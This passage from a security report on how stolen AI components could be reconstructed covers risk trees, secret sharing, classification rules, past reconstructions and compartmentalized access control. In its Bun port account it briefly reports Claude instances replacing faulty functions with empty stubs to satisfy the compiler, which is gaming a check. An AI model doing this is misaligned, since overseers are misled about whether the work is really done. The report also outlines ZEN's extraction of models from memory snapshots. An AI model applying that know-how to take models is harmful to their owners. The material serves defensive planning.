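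A company that knows nothing about these connections can still calculate the lowest and highest possible totals. With the original leaf values, these are zero and 12%. The total reaches 12% only if every theft of the recipe includes the code, every such thief has computing power and a harness, and none of these thefts overlap with the 2% chance of stolen weights. It is zero only if every thief who gets the weights lacks a usable harness and nobody gets all three requirements for training. Neither extreme is realistic, but the range is much wider than a reader would expect from "about 2.0%".

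The probabilities in the leaves are guesses too, and some will be badly wrong, but those errors could go in either direction. Assuming independence at an AND node usually makes a company underestimate its risk, because the most important common causes make several thefts likely at once.

### Varying the inputs

The best way to use such a tree is to change one input at a time and see which changes matter. The table does this for the invented example, first with separate accounts for the recipe and the training code, and then with one account that gives access to both.

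| Change | Total, separate accounts | Total, one shared account |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| The private harness never leaks | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| No public harness is good enough | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Nobody can steal the weights | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| Theft of the weights is twice as likely | 3.7% | 7.2% |
| Nobody can steal the training code | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| The outsider certainly has the computing power | 2.4% | 9.7% |

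The company should concentrate on protecting the weights if the recipe and the training code are under separate accounts, but if one account opens both, protecting the code reduces the risk far more. The company therefore needs to find out who can open each item before it decides where to spend money. This is usually easier than improving the guesses in the leaves, because access records can show which accounts, machines and administrators several items have in common. Moving the recipe and the code to separate accounts would remove much of the extra risk that a shared account creates.

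It also helps to make a separate tree for each kind of attacker, because averaging very different attackers gives an estimate that fits none of them. A lone amateur (OC1 on RAND's scale) has almost no chance of training a large model, while a leading state's top-priority operation has ample computing power and a better chance of getting the weights. Each estimator should independently give a low, middle and high value for each leaf, so that one confident colleague doesn't sway the others.

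Published ratings can help identify the branches, but they don't provide the probabilities. The experts in the RAND study gave yes-or-no answers about whether each attack was feasible for each attacker, and the team combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high rating therefore means that many experts considered an attack feasible. It doesn't measure the chance that anyone will carry it out successfully in a given year. The team also didn't try to quantify the effects of particular thefts, although it mentions forecasting studies that did.

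A company therefore shouldn't treat 2.0% as a measurement or use it to tell its board that the risk is acceptable. The ranking of defences is more useful, especially if it stays the same under most reasonable inputs. In the example, harness secrecy ranks near the bottom with either arrangement of accounts, as long as a good public harness exists.

### Secret sharing and split source code

Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* describes a way to divide a secret number into shares so that a chosen number of shares, the threshold, recovers it completely, while any fewer reveal nothing about it. A company might hope to avoid these calculations by similarly dividing its code so that no single piece is useful.

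Suppose the secret is the number 5, there are three holders, and any two of them should be able to recover it. The method uses arithmetic that wraps round at 11, much as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12, so 11 counts as 0 and 14 counts as 3. The person dividing the secret picks a random multiplier from 0 to 10. Say it is 3. Each holder's share is the secret plus the multiplier times the holder's number:

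- Holder 1 gets 5 + 3 × 1 = 8.
- Holder 2 gets 5 + 3 × 2 = 11, which counts as 0.
- Holder 3 gets 5 + 3 × 3 = 14, which counts as 3.

Holders 1 and 2 can recover the secret together. The multiplier is the difference between their shares, 0 − 8 = −8, which wraps round to 3. Subtracting 3 from holder 1's share of 8 gives the secret, 5. Holder 3 could also recover the secret with either of the others.

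Without another share, holder 1 knows only that the secret plus the multiplier equals 8. The secret could be 0 if the multiplier is 8, 7 if the multiplier is 1, or 10 if the multiplier is 9, since 19 wraps round to 8. Every possible secret fits exactly one multiplier, and all the multipliers were equally likely, so the share gives the holder no reason to favor one secret over another. A faster computer wouldn't help. For a higher threshold, the method adds more random numbers to the formula.

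Cutting a secret into pieces doesn't have this effect. An eight-digit code has 100 million possible values. Someone who gets the first four digits has only 10,000 left to try, so having half of the digits rules out 99.99% of the possible values.

Split source code is closer to the cut-up code number than to Shamir's shares, because each piece reveals something about the missing pieces. Programmers use descriptive names and comments so that other people can understand each file. A file that calls a missing function also shows what that function receives and what it should return.

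A more basic difference is that the holder of one share has to find the number 5, while an outsider with half of a program can use any code that does the same job as the missing half. Even if the stolen half holds no clues to the rest, the outsider might be able to download or write a replacement. A small leak may be nearly worthless, but it may also contain the only ten lines that nobody could have replaced, so source code has no threshold below which a company can be sure that a leak is harmless.

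A company can still encrypt its code and divide the key by Shamir's method, which is a sensible way to protect a backup. But engineers have to read the code to work on it, and a computer needs it in readable form to run it, so the secret is whole again at those times. RAND's third insight security level, ISL3, includes bringing protected data together only when a job needs it and protecting the computer's working memory. These measures reduce the time and the number of places in which a thief can find everything, but they don't give the mathematical guarantee that Shamir's shares have.

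Even that guarantee covers only what the shares reveal, not how easily someone can steal them. If each of three shares has a 10% chance of theft and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least two is 2.8%. If one administrator's account opens all three, so that a thief who gets one gets them all, the chance is 10%.

### Classification by compilation

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which sets out how the US government classifies national security information, has a rule for collections that need a higher classification than their parts. This rule is known as classification by compilation.

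The order allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the compilation reveals an association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. For instance, the maintenance schedules of twenty radar stations may together show when a stretch of coast has no radar cover, even though each schedule may be harmless alone.

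The order appears to still be in force in October 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2025) was still describing declassification procedures under it in December 2025. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026), Lauren Harper writes that classification is governed almost exclusively by executive order and links to the National Archives' page on this one.

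Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information in the US, doesn't apply to most private AI code. The government can classify information only if it owns or controls the information, or if the information was produced by or for the government. A company that writes code under a defence contract could therefore come under the order, but one that develops a model for its own customers normally would not. If a contractor produces material it believes should be classified, it must protect the material and promptly send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide.

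A private company can still use the test. Of the thief's three documents, the list of settings gives numbers and the description of the data mixture gives proportions. Together they show which numbers work with which data, and the log of failed experiments shows which nearby combinations don't. None of the documents reveals this alone, so the company can justify a higher label for the set than for any single document. The higher label should affect who can open the shared folder that holds all three and who can search across them with an AI assistant.

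The most useful part of the test is writing down the additional relationship that a collection reveals and its separate parts don't. Someone who can't state that relationship has no grounds for applying the higher label. Ordinary markings can't replace this explanation, because they normally show which portions of a document are sensitive, and every portion of a compilation may be harmless on its own.

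The order contains other limits that a company could copy. An official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify something, the official must leave it unclassified, and if the doubt is about the level, the lower level applies. Officials may not classify information to hide violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. A company labels code to protect itself from competitors, so it can't adopt the rule about competition, but the rules about violations of law and embarrassment would be sensible limits on any labelling scheme.

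### The mosaic argument

The mosaic argument goes further than classification by compilation. It would let officials withhold a single harmless item because an adversary could combine it with items they already have or may get later. The name refers to the tiles of a mosaic, which mean little individually.

Mosaic reasoning matters most when someone asks the government for a document. *Exemption 1*, a guide by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, covers the exception in the US Freedom of Information Act that lets agencies withhold information properly classified under an executive order. Courts have also accepted mosaic reasoning under other exceptions. In 2003 a federal appeals court let the Justice Department withhold the names of people it had detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly because a complete list might help terrorists work out the course of the investigation.

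This is partly right, because attackers do combine sources, and an employee who releases one item can't know what an attacker already has. The AND node in the tree follows the same logic. If an outsider has every piece but one, the whole risk depends on the missing piece, even if it looks unimportant.

Without limits, the mosaic argument can justify withholding almost anything, because any fact could be the one that completes an adversary's picture. A person who requests a document can't show otherwise without knowing what the adversary has, and a judge often can't either. The legal scholar David Pozen made this kind of criticism in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005.

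The broader record gives reason to worry about how officials would use such freedom. Harper describes cases in which the State Department approves a document for release and the CIA insists that it stay secret, and she blames the lack of objective standards. A single decision to classify can also spread widely. In 2017, the last year with usable figures, US agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, in which people carry existing classifications over into new documents. Congress had already passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, which the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* covers. The 2017 figures include all kinds of classification and don't show how often officials relied on the mosaic argument.

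An AI company can make the same mistake if a manager who has read about reconstruction claims that every configuration file, meeting note and menu function might help somebody complete the system. To make that claim convincing, the manager should name the other pieces, estimate whether the outsider can get them, and show how much the risk falls if this piece stays secret. In the invented example, the claim fails for the harness, because keeping it secret lowers the total risk only from 2.04% to 1.99%. The claim easily holds for the training code when it shares an account with the recipe, because protecting the code lowers the total risk from 5.7% to 1.6%.

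A manager who wants secrecy can also choose numbers that support it, so somebody other than the item's owner should check them. Obama's order is a model here too, because it encourages people with authorised access to challenge classifications they believe are wrong, protects them from retaliation and gives them a review by an impartial official or panel. Harper proposes going further by paying government employees whose good-faith challenges succeed and financially penalising senior leaders at agencies that habitually classify too much.

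## What past reconstructions show

Filling in the leaves of an AND-OR tree requires guessing how well an outsider could replace or rewrite each missing part, and past reconstructions make those guesses less arbitrary. The evidence comes from an accidental leak, a company rewriting its own program, benchmarks, academic reproductions and two episodes in the history of nuclear weapons. No public case fully matches the feared one, in which somebody steals part of a leading company's AI system and builds the rest.

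### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, users noticed that a new release of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a source map. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the map gave access to nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leak exposed the harness but not any Claude model's weights.

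The security company Trend Micro attributes the leak to a file that lists what to leave out of the released package. The list didn't include source maps, debugging files that Anthropic's build tool, Bun, produces by default. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the source map pointed to a zip archive of the source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Both accounts could be true, since a source map can refer to code stored elsewhere.

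Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, its normal safeguards failed to stop the file's release, which is about as worrying. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

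Copies spread within hours, and *Inside Claude Code* counts more than 40,000 forks (personal copies of a repository on GitHub). Anthropic responded with takedown notices under US copyright law. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* both report about 8,100 notices or requests, but that figure probably counts repositories. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which reposts a PCMag story, quotes GitHub as saying it processed notices against a whole network of 8,100 repositories. Anthropic later reduced its request to one repository and 96 forks. According to the blog post *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, people had by then also stored the code on decentralised platforms that ignore such notices.

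The same post describes the best-known rewrite, which became known as Claw-Code. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer and an exceptionally heavy user of Claude Code, rewrote the tool's core architecture within hours of the leak. Jin could read the harness's complete source code but did not have Anthropic's model.

Jin could plausibly have had a working agent by breakfast. The smallest harness in Barbaste and colleagues' study needs only about 100 lines, so a skilled developer could write the core of one in a morning without seeing any leaked code. Building an equivalent of all 512,000 lines would be a much larger achievement. The project's stars and forks on GitHub show that people were interested, but they are not evidence that the rewrite matched the original. Testing that would require running both with the same model on the same tasks and comparing the results, costs and errors. No such comparison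 seems to be public.

Competitors could benefit from the leak without rewriting anything. Axios reports that the code contained dozens of feature flags, switches that keep unreleased features hidden. The flags revealed plans for an assistant that keeps working in the background and for a way to carry lessons from one session to the next. Paz also worried that details of Anthropic's internal interfaces might help somebody trying to get around its safeguards.

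The harness itself was a smaller loss. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* points out that outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code from its released versions, and that OpenAI publishes parts of its own harness. eWeek infers from Anthropic's secrecy that the company considered the harness among its most valuable assets, but that inference is shaky because companies keep most of their code private by default.

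### The Bun port

About six weeks after the leak, a rewrite of similar size met a much higher standard of proof. Claude Code depends on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside a web browser. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the Zig programming language. He wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that were causing Bun to crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this in 11 days in May 2026, using about 50 automated workflows in Claude Code and an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

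He started with 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's usual patterns in Rust, and had the result written down as a guide. Another workflow recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he set the workflows to translate all 1,448.

One instance of Claude translated each file. Two others checked the changes for mistakes without seeing the translator's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections. At peak, 64 instances worked at once and together produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

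None of the translated code worked at first. After Sumner's workflows resolved circular dependencies between parts of the program, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Some instances replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds. Once the program ran, the workflows repeatedly ran Bun's existing tests and fixed what failed, which reduced the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. On one version of Linux, the final suite had 60,624 tests and almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner says he skipped or deleted none of them.

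The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or roughly 31 cents per original line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in a flattering account, but his account has some outside confirmation. The software developer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released Claude Code program and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026).

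A thief with the complete source of a harness could do something similar, perhaps to hide where the code came from or to fit it into another product. On RAND's scale of attackers, $165,000 is far beyond the $10,000 budget of OC2 but well within the $1 million budget of OC3. Software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded from the port that projects are no longer locked into their programming languages. A company therefore can't expect an unusual language or an awkward code structure to protect its code for long.

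The port is weaker evidence about reconstruction from fragments, because Sumner had the whole program, five years' experience with it and a test suite that worked with either language. Someone who steals half a program has to guess what the other half did and may have no tests to check those guesses.

Even with all these advantages, the port introduced 19 known faults, which the Bun team has since fixed. In one case the translation contained a placeholder of 64 where the original used 2,048. This lowered the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the limit. The complete test suite had passed despite the wrong number. Bun's developers could look up the right value in the old source, but an outsider missing a configuration file would have no original to check.

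### Agents that rebuild research code from papers

Rebuilding a program from a description is harder than translating existing code. *PaperBench*, which Starace and colleagues at OpenAI published in April 2025, measures how well AI agents can do this. The agents are given 20 machine-learning papers and must write code that repeats the experiments, without looking at the original code. The papers' authors helped divide the work into 8,316 separately graded requirements, which cover whether the code is there, whether it runs and whether the results match the paper's.

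The best agent, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average. On three of the papers, machine learning PhDs and PhD students scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6%. The model led in the early hours but then made little progress, and the people overtook it after about a day.

Later agents scored much higher on a cheaper version of the benchmark that checks the code without running it. In 2025, researchers at the University of Hong Kong reported that their system, DeepCode, averaged 73.5% on that version. On the three-paper subset, they reported 75.9%, compared with 72.4% for the human experts. These scores are hard to interpret because an AI grader judges from reading the code whether it implements what the paper describes. Two AI reviewers had checked each of Sumner's translated files, yet none of the code worked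 at that point.

*ResearchCodeBench* (Hua et al., 2025) is closer to the situation of someone with a stolen fragment of code. It takes the code for 20 recent papers and removes the passages that implement each paper's new idea. A model receives the paper and the surrounding code, and must fill the gap with code that passes tests when run. The best model solved 37.3% of the 212 tasks.

All these scores come from old models, and the Bun port suggests that current ones would do considerably better at the programming. They may have improved less at recovering details that a paper leaves out. A model can fill such a gap with a sensible default, but if the researchers used something else, it can detect the difference only by comparing its results with theirs.

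For a company estimating its own risk, published results matter almost as much as published methods, because an outsider can use a table of scores to check whether a reconstruction has worked. No such table is public for a secret training recipe, but the outsider can still compare a new model with the company's released product.

### Open reproductions of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper describing the training method, but not the training code or data. The central technique was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model tries each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Several groups set out to reproduce the training.

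The first results came within days. In a project called TinyZero, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a three-billion-parameter model on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The team put the computing cost at under $30. The model learned to check and revise its own attempts, which reproduced the behaviour that had attracted the most attention, but only in one simple game.

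Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, started a broader project called Open R1. By May 2025 the company had trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 350,000 worked solutions written by R1. The model roughly matched one of the small models DeepSeek had released alongside R1. This result is useful for making small reasoning models, but it depended on access to R1. It showed that Hugging Face could pass on R1's abilities, but not that it could create them independently.

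The most informative attempt came in March 2025 from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and Tsinghua University. Yu and colleagues describe it in *DAPO*. They started from the same public 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had used in one of its smaller experiments. DeepSeek's version scored 47% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. When Yu and colleagues applied the published method in its basic form, they got 30%. They suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details, because other groups were having similar trouble.

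They closed the gap by changing the training one element at a time. The score improved when they better handled answers that ran past the length limit. It also improved when they left out problems that the model always solved or always failed, because the model learns nothing when all its answers to a problem get the same mark. This last change raised the score from 42% to 50%, slightly above DeepSeek's result, with about half as many training steps as DeepSeek used.

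An experienced laboratory took about two months from the publication of R1 to replace the missing details of a 32-billion-parameter run. The team knew what score was possible, so they could tell that 30% meant something was wrong. None of these projects trained a model as large as R1, which has 671 billion parameters and scored 79.8% on the same examination. A group repeating the entire training would also have had to produce the base model, whose weights DeepSeek had published.

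The 17-point gap between the basic method and DeepSeek's result roughly indicates how much a recipe's hidden details can improve results. Relying on their secrecy is risky, however, because a well-equipped rival recovered them without stealing anything.

### Recovering a model from a running machine

An outsider with access to a working copy of an AI system may be able to reconstruct it without its source code or a description. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a tool called ZEN that reconstructs a model from a snapshot of the memory of the computer running it. Their paper *Is This Your AI?* presents ZEN as a tool for investigators to test a closed model for hidden flaws, or to show that a company has used open-source code in breach of its licence. A thief with the same access could use the same technique.

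*Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) describes ZEN, a system that relies on the fact that a program has to decrypt a model and its code before using them. ZEN first uses existing methods to find the model's weights and the arrangement of its layers in memory. It then collects the program's bytecode, the intermediate instructions that Python produces from source code, and keeps the parts that implement those layers. Next, it compares the result with a library of known public models to find the one the developers built on. Finally, it identifies the developers' changes and applies them to a fresh copy of that public model.

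In one example, the memory of a drone with a customised vision model contained 59,054 functions, of which 342 belonged to the model. ZEN identified the base as YOLOv5, a public model for detecting objects in images. It found nine added classes (templates that bundle data with the functions that use it), eight added functions and three changed functions. The patched copy had the same accuracy as the original.

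The full test covered seven public base models and 14 customised versions. ZEN identified the right base and produced a running model for all 21, even when the developers had changed 83.3% of the functions that implement the model. Exporting only the weights and structure to ONNX, a common format for exchanging models, failed for 13 of the 14 customised systems because the format had no definitions for their custom code. Stolen weights can therefore be unusable without a small amount of code, at least until somebody rewrites it.

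The evidence is weaker than the success rate suggests. The seven unmodified models were easy cases. Even if the other 14 were a random sample of customised systems, a tool that worked on 81% of such systems would have about a 5% chance of succeeding with all 14. But they weren't a random sample. The researchers took them from public research, and each was built on a model in ZEN's library. The largest had eight billion parameters, far fewer than R1.

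The checks also varied in strength. Oygenblik and colleagues ran the vision models on standard test data, and the scores matched the originals' exactly. For the Llama language models, they read the output for 100 samples of text and judged whether it was reasonable. The reported 100% for the Llama models shows that they ran and wrote sensible text, but doesn't prove that their output was identical to the originals'.

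ZEN also needs a good snapshot of memory that the hardware has not encrypted, and the prototype only works with systems written in Python on common frameworks. An outsider who uses a model over the internet has no such snapshot. But a company that installs a model on customers' machines, or in a drone that somebody could capture, may be giving outsiders the access they need. Those outsiders would still lack the training code and data, so they could run and adjust the model but couldn't repeat the training.

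### Two tests with nuclear weapons

In 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, one of the two main American nuclear weapons laboratories, began the Nth Country Experiment to learn whether a country without nuclear weapons could design one from open publications. Over the course of the project, it hired three young physicists, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, who had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons.

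The physicists could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the test in writing, and experienced weapons designers calculated the result. They finished after about three person-years of work over two and a half years. A heavily redacted, declassified summary from 1967 indicates that the laboratory's experts found the design credible.

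The experiment is good evidence that knowledge of the basic design was already a weak barrier in the 1960s, but it provides much less evidence about the difficulty of making a weapon. Nobody built the device, and the physicists didn't have to produce the nuclear material. Because experts calculated test results for them, they also avoided the failed experiments and faulty measurements of a real programme. The equivalent for an AI system would be a plausible design document produced with the help of a very good test suite.

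In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on the principle of the hydrogen bomb (*United States v. Progressive*). Morland, a journalist and former Air Force pilot without advanced scientific training, had spent several months piecing the principle together. He read encyclopaedias and other public material, visited weapons facilities and interviewed people who worked on the subject.

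The government argued that information from public sources could become dangerous when combined, the reasoning behind classification by compilation. In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned the article. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide to a bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. The government abandoned the case in September, after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter containing similar ideas by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November and, soon afterwards, his correction to part of the explanation.

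Both sides were partly right. Morland had worked out much of what the government wanted to keep secret, and readers could infer from the lawsuit that he was close. But his explanation was general and at first partly wrong, and no one tested it by building anything. Warren asked whether the article could help someone develop a bomb faster, which was a better question than whether a reader could build one from the article alone. A leaked training recipe could give a rival similarly limited help by sparing it some failed experiments.

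### What can't be written down

The best-known argument that a design is not enough to rebuild a weapon comes from *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They drew on interviews with weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, who relied on judgement acquired over years of working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if people stopped designing and testing weapons for long enough, much of this knowledge would disappear with the people who held it, and a later generation would have to do some of the inventing again, even with the documents.

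Early nuclear weapons programs provide some evidence that tacit knowledge matters in reconstruction. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years after the war to test a copy. Britain had sent scientists to work on the American project, but still needed more than five years to test a bomb after deciding to build one in January 1947. Neither case isolates the effect of tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium.

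In a 1974 study of laboratories trying to build a new type of laser, the sociologist Harry Collins found none that had succeeded using only published descriptions. Every successful group had been in contact with people who already had a working laser of that type, though such contact didn't guarantee success.

Sometimes people can make something without knowing everything their process depends on. In the 2000s, the US government needed to make more of a classified material code-named Fogbank for its older warheads. The original factory had closed, few of its staff remained, and the new product failed to match the old. Los Alamos eventually found that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential. The original makers hadn't known this, so they couldn't have recorded it. A training pipeline could contain something similar, such as a fault in the data filter that happens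 to improve the model.

The comparison with AI has limits, mainly because AI developers can repeat their experiments more often. A weapons programme can run few full tests, whereas a programmer can run a harness thousands of times a day. Large training runs are somewhere in between. Yu and colleagues recovered the missing details of R1's method by experiment, but each experiment used many expensive chips. On this evidence, a lack of tacit knowledge should delay an outsider by days for a harness and by months for a training method, if the outsider already has skilled staff and enough computing power.

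### Which part was the bottleneck

The builders began with very different materials, and the part that held them back changed accordingly.

| Case | What the builders had | Time | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code rewrites | Full source of the harness | Hours for a first version | Matching the behaviour of the whole program; a comparable model |
| Bun port | Full source, tests and the original developer | 11 days | Finding and fixing errors |
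| *PaperBench* | A published paper | Up to 48 hours for the human experts | Getting experiments to run and match |
| R1 reproductions | Paper, R1's weights and other public models | Days to months | Unpublished training details and computing power |
| ZEN | Memory snapshot and a library of public models | Automated | Access to the machine's memory |
| Nth Country Experiment | Open publications and calculated test results | Two and a half years | Materials, manufacture and real tests, all outside the experiment |
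| *The Progressive* | Open publications, visits and interviews | Several months | Everything beyond the general principle |

Writing the code was not the main bottleneck in any of these cases. Sumner's workflows produced most of the code in the first few days, and the rest of the time went to making it work. A company estimating how likely an outsider is to rewrite a missing module should therefore start with a high probability if the outsider has the surrounding code and a way to test the result. The estimate should be much lower for a missing training recipe, and lower still if the outsider can't afford repeated experiments.

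The cases also suggest that companies may underrate how sensitive their tests are. Bun's test suite made an 11-day port possible, the Nth Country physicists relied on answers from experts, and Yu and colleagues knew from DeepSeek's published score that their first attempt had fallen short. A thief who takes a training pipeline together with its tests, expected results and logs of normal runs can find mistakes that would otherwise waste weeks of computing. Those files may contain no valuable technique, so a company that labels each file separately could give them a low security level. They belong at the same level as the code they check, preferably stored under a different account.

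## Dividing the code and limiting who can read it

Keeping the training code and its tests under different accounts does little if the same people can open both. Each person who can read the code is someone a thief can trick, bribe or hack, and programs that read code on people's behalf add more targets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make the central principle of their framework compartments, each a set of code and documents with its own list of authorised readers. The experts they consulted disagreed about several measures but strongly agreed that protecting insights depends on dividing them up.

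Dividing the code into compartments limits how much one theft exposes, but it helps less with a secret as small as the ten-line training trick. The whole trick fits inside one compartment, so the company can only limit how many people can read that compartment.

### Methods of controlling access

Role-based access control gives people permissions according to their jobs. A company might let training engineers read the training repository and product engineers read the harness, so a thief who steals a product engineer's password can't open the training code. This is inexpensive, and RAND includes it starting at ISL2, the second of its insight security levels. But roles are often broad, so the person who maintains the data loader may have the same "training engineer" access as the inventor of the ten-line trick. People who change teams also tend to keep their old roles until somebody revokes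 those roles.

Attribute-based access control, which RAND adds at ISL3, checks several facts whenever someone requests a file. These might include the person's role, project, compartment and location, and the state of their laptop. A stolen password then won't work from an unknown computer. But someone has to keep all these facts correct, and one outdated record can lock an engineer out of files they need. As the rules multiply, it also gets harder to work out who can read a particular file.

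Administrators need powerful access, but they rarely need it all day. Under just-in-time access, also part of ISL3, an administrator requests extra rights for a stated reason, such as a repair. The system removes the rights after a set time and records how the administrator used them. A thief who takes over the account between repairs gets only ordinary rights. The thief can still wait for the next repair or invent one, so somebody has to check the reason for each request. Requesting and checking also delay the work, which does the most harm when a system has failed and needs fixing quickly.

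Two-person approval stops a thief or dishonest employee from acting alone. RAND requires it at ISL4 for the most sensitive insights. Thiergart and colleagues consider it particularly important because private companies have limited means of vetting staff against sophisticated adversaries. A company can build the second approval into its software, or give each person only part of a cryptographic key. US government guidance reproduced in Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when safety depends on an immediate response. A more common problem is that approvers who get many requests, such as twenty a day, stop reading them.

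All these methods rely on software that grants or refuses requests. Someone who steals a backup disk or takes over a storage server may be able to bypass that software. If each compartment is encrypted with its own keys, this thief gets unreadable files, and one compartment's keys don't unlock the others. ISL4 requires separate keys and, where feasible, separate systems for managing them. Separate keys make sharing harder, because staff have to decrypt and re-encrypt a file to move it between compartments. Losing a key can also mean losing the code. Separate keys don't stop a thief who has logged in as an authorised reader, because the system decrypts files for that reader.

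### From need-to-know habits to separate buildings

RAND's first level has no compartments. It consists of the basic security a company needs before compartments can work, such as strong logins and monitoring of laptops and servers.

At ISL2, staff maintain compartments mainly by habit. Managers share sensitive research only with the people who need it, and anyone who wants wider access has to explain why. This takes few resources, but it depends on the judgement of every manager who receives a request.

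At ISL3, the company formalizes this habit by writing down which compartments exist, what belongs in each and who may read it. Each compartment has a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, and the list explaining the codewords is also sensitive. The identity system, which handles logins and permissions, enforces the lists of readers, so a person removed from a list loses access to every connected repository. Readers sign a confidentiality agreement for each compartment. Monitoring software records what moves between compartments and raises an alert if, for example, somebody repeatedly copies material from several of them into one place.

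ISL4 adds separate keys and much stricter control of copies. When someone exports part of a protected file, the operating system marks the new file as protected and blocks it from going to an unapproved destination. Compartments share as few databases and file systems as possible. Independent testers try to break through each boundary, looking for forgotten routes as well as software flaws.

At ISL5, the most sensitive compartments have their own staff, who can't have access to another compartment at the same time. Staff who transfer may first have a cooling-off period. The compartments occupy isolated, shielded facilities, and data moves between them on removable media, with two people present. Key compartments also use different vendors and cloud accounts, so an attacker who compromises one supplier is less likely to reach them all.

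Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think ISL3 is within the range of what security-conscious defence contractors already do. They describe ISL4 and ISL5 as a fundamentally different way of operating, which may require government help. ISL5 facilities can take years to build and approve.

The study leaves each company to decide where to draw the boundaries. Its examples include separating new model designs from methods of processing training data, and research prototypes from the systems that customers use. The most valuable boundary for preventing reconstruction separates items that an outsider needs together and can't easily replace, such as the training recipe and the training code in the AND-OR tree. Dividing an ordinary coding harness would achieve much less.

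### ALPINE and SUMMIT

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with their imaginary company, whose training team holds the secret recipe. Dr Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixtures of data. From ISL3 onwards, the training team's compartment has the codeword ALPINE and Dr Chen's has SUMMIT.

| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an attacker gains |
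|---|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it | The recipe, from any of those accounts or from her laptop |
| ISL1 | She opens the training team's repository | The recipe and everything else, from any employee's account |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary | From her account, her own team's material and the summary |
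| ISL3 | An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that omits the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel | All of SUMMIT's material, but further requests to other compartments may raise an alert |
| ISL4 | Two ALPINE staff approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark and goes to SUMMIT under a new key | Nothing from ALPINE's encrypted files, even with full control of SUMMIT's servers |
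| ISL5 | Administrative staff pass on her request, and two people hand over the summary on removable media | SUMMIT's material; reaching ALPINE requires a separate physical operation or recruiting somebody inside it |

The attacker in Dr Chen's account loses access to the recipe at ISL2, which is also one of the cheapest steps. The later levels protect the recipe against more capable attackers, such as those who can take over servers or place an employee in the company.

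The story always starts the attacker on Dr Chen's side, which makes the compartments look especially effective. A spy in ALPINE who works on the recipe can learn it at any level, even if the strictest rules make it hard to take files out. Two-person approval doesn't stop the spy from remembering what they have read. Dividing the company still keeps this spy away from SUMMIT's methods, and it reduces the number of jobs in which a spy could learn the recipe.

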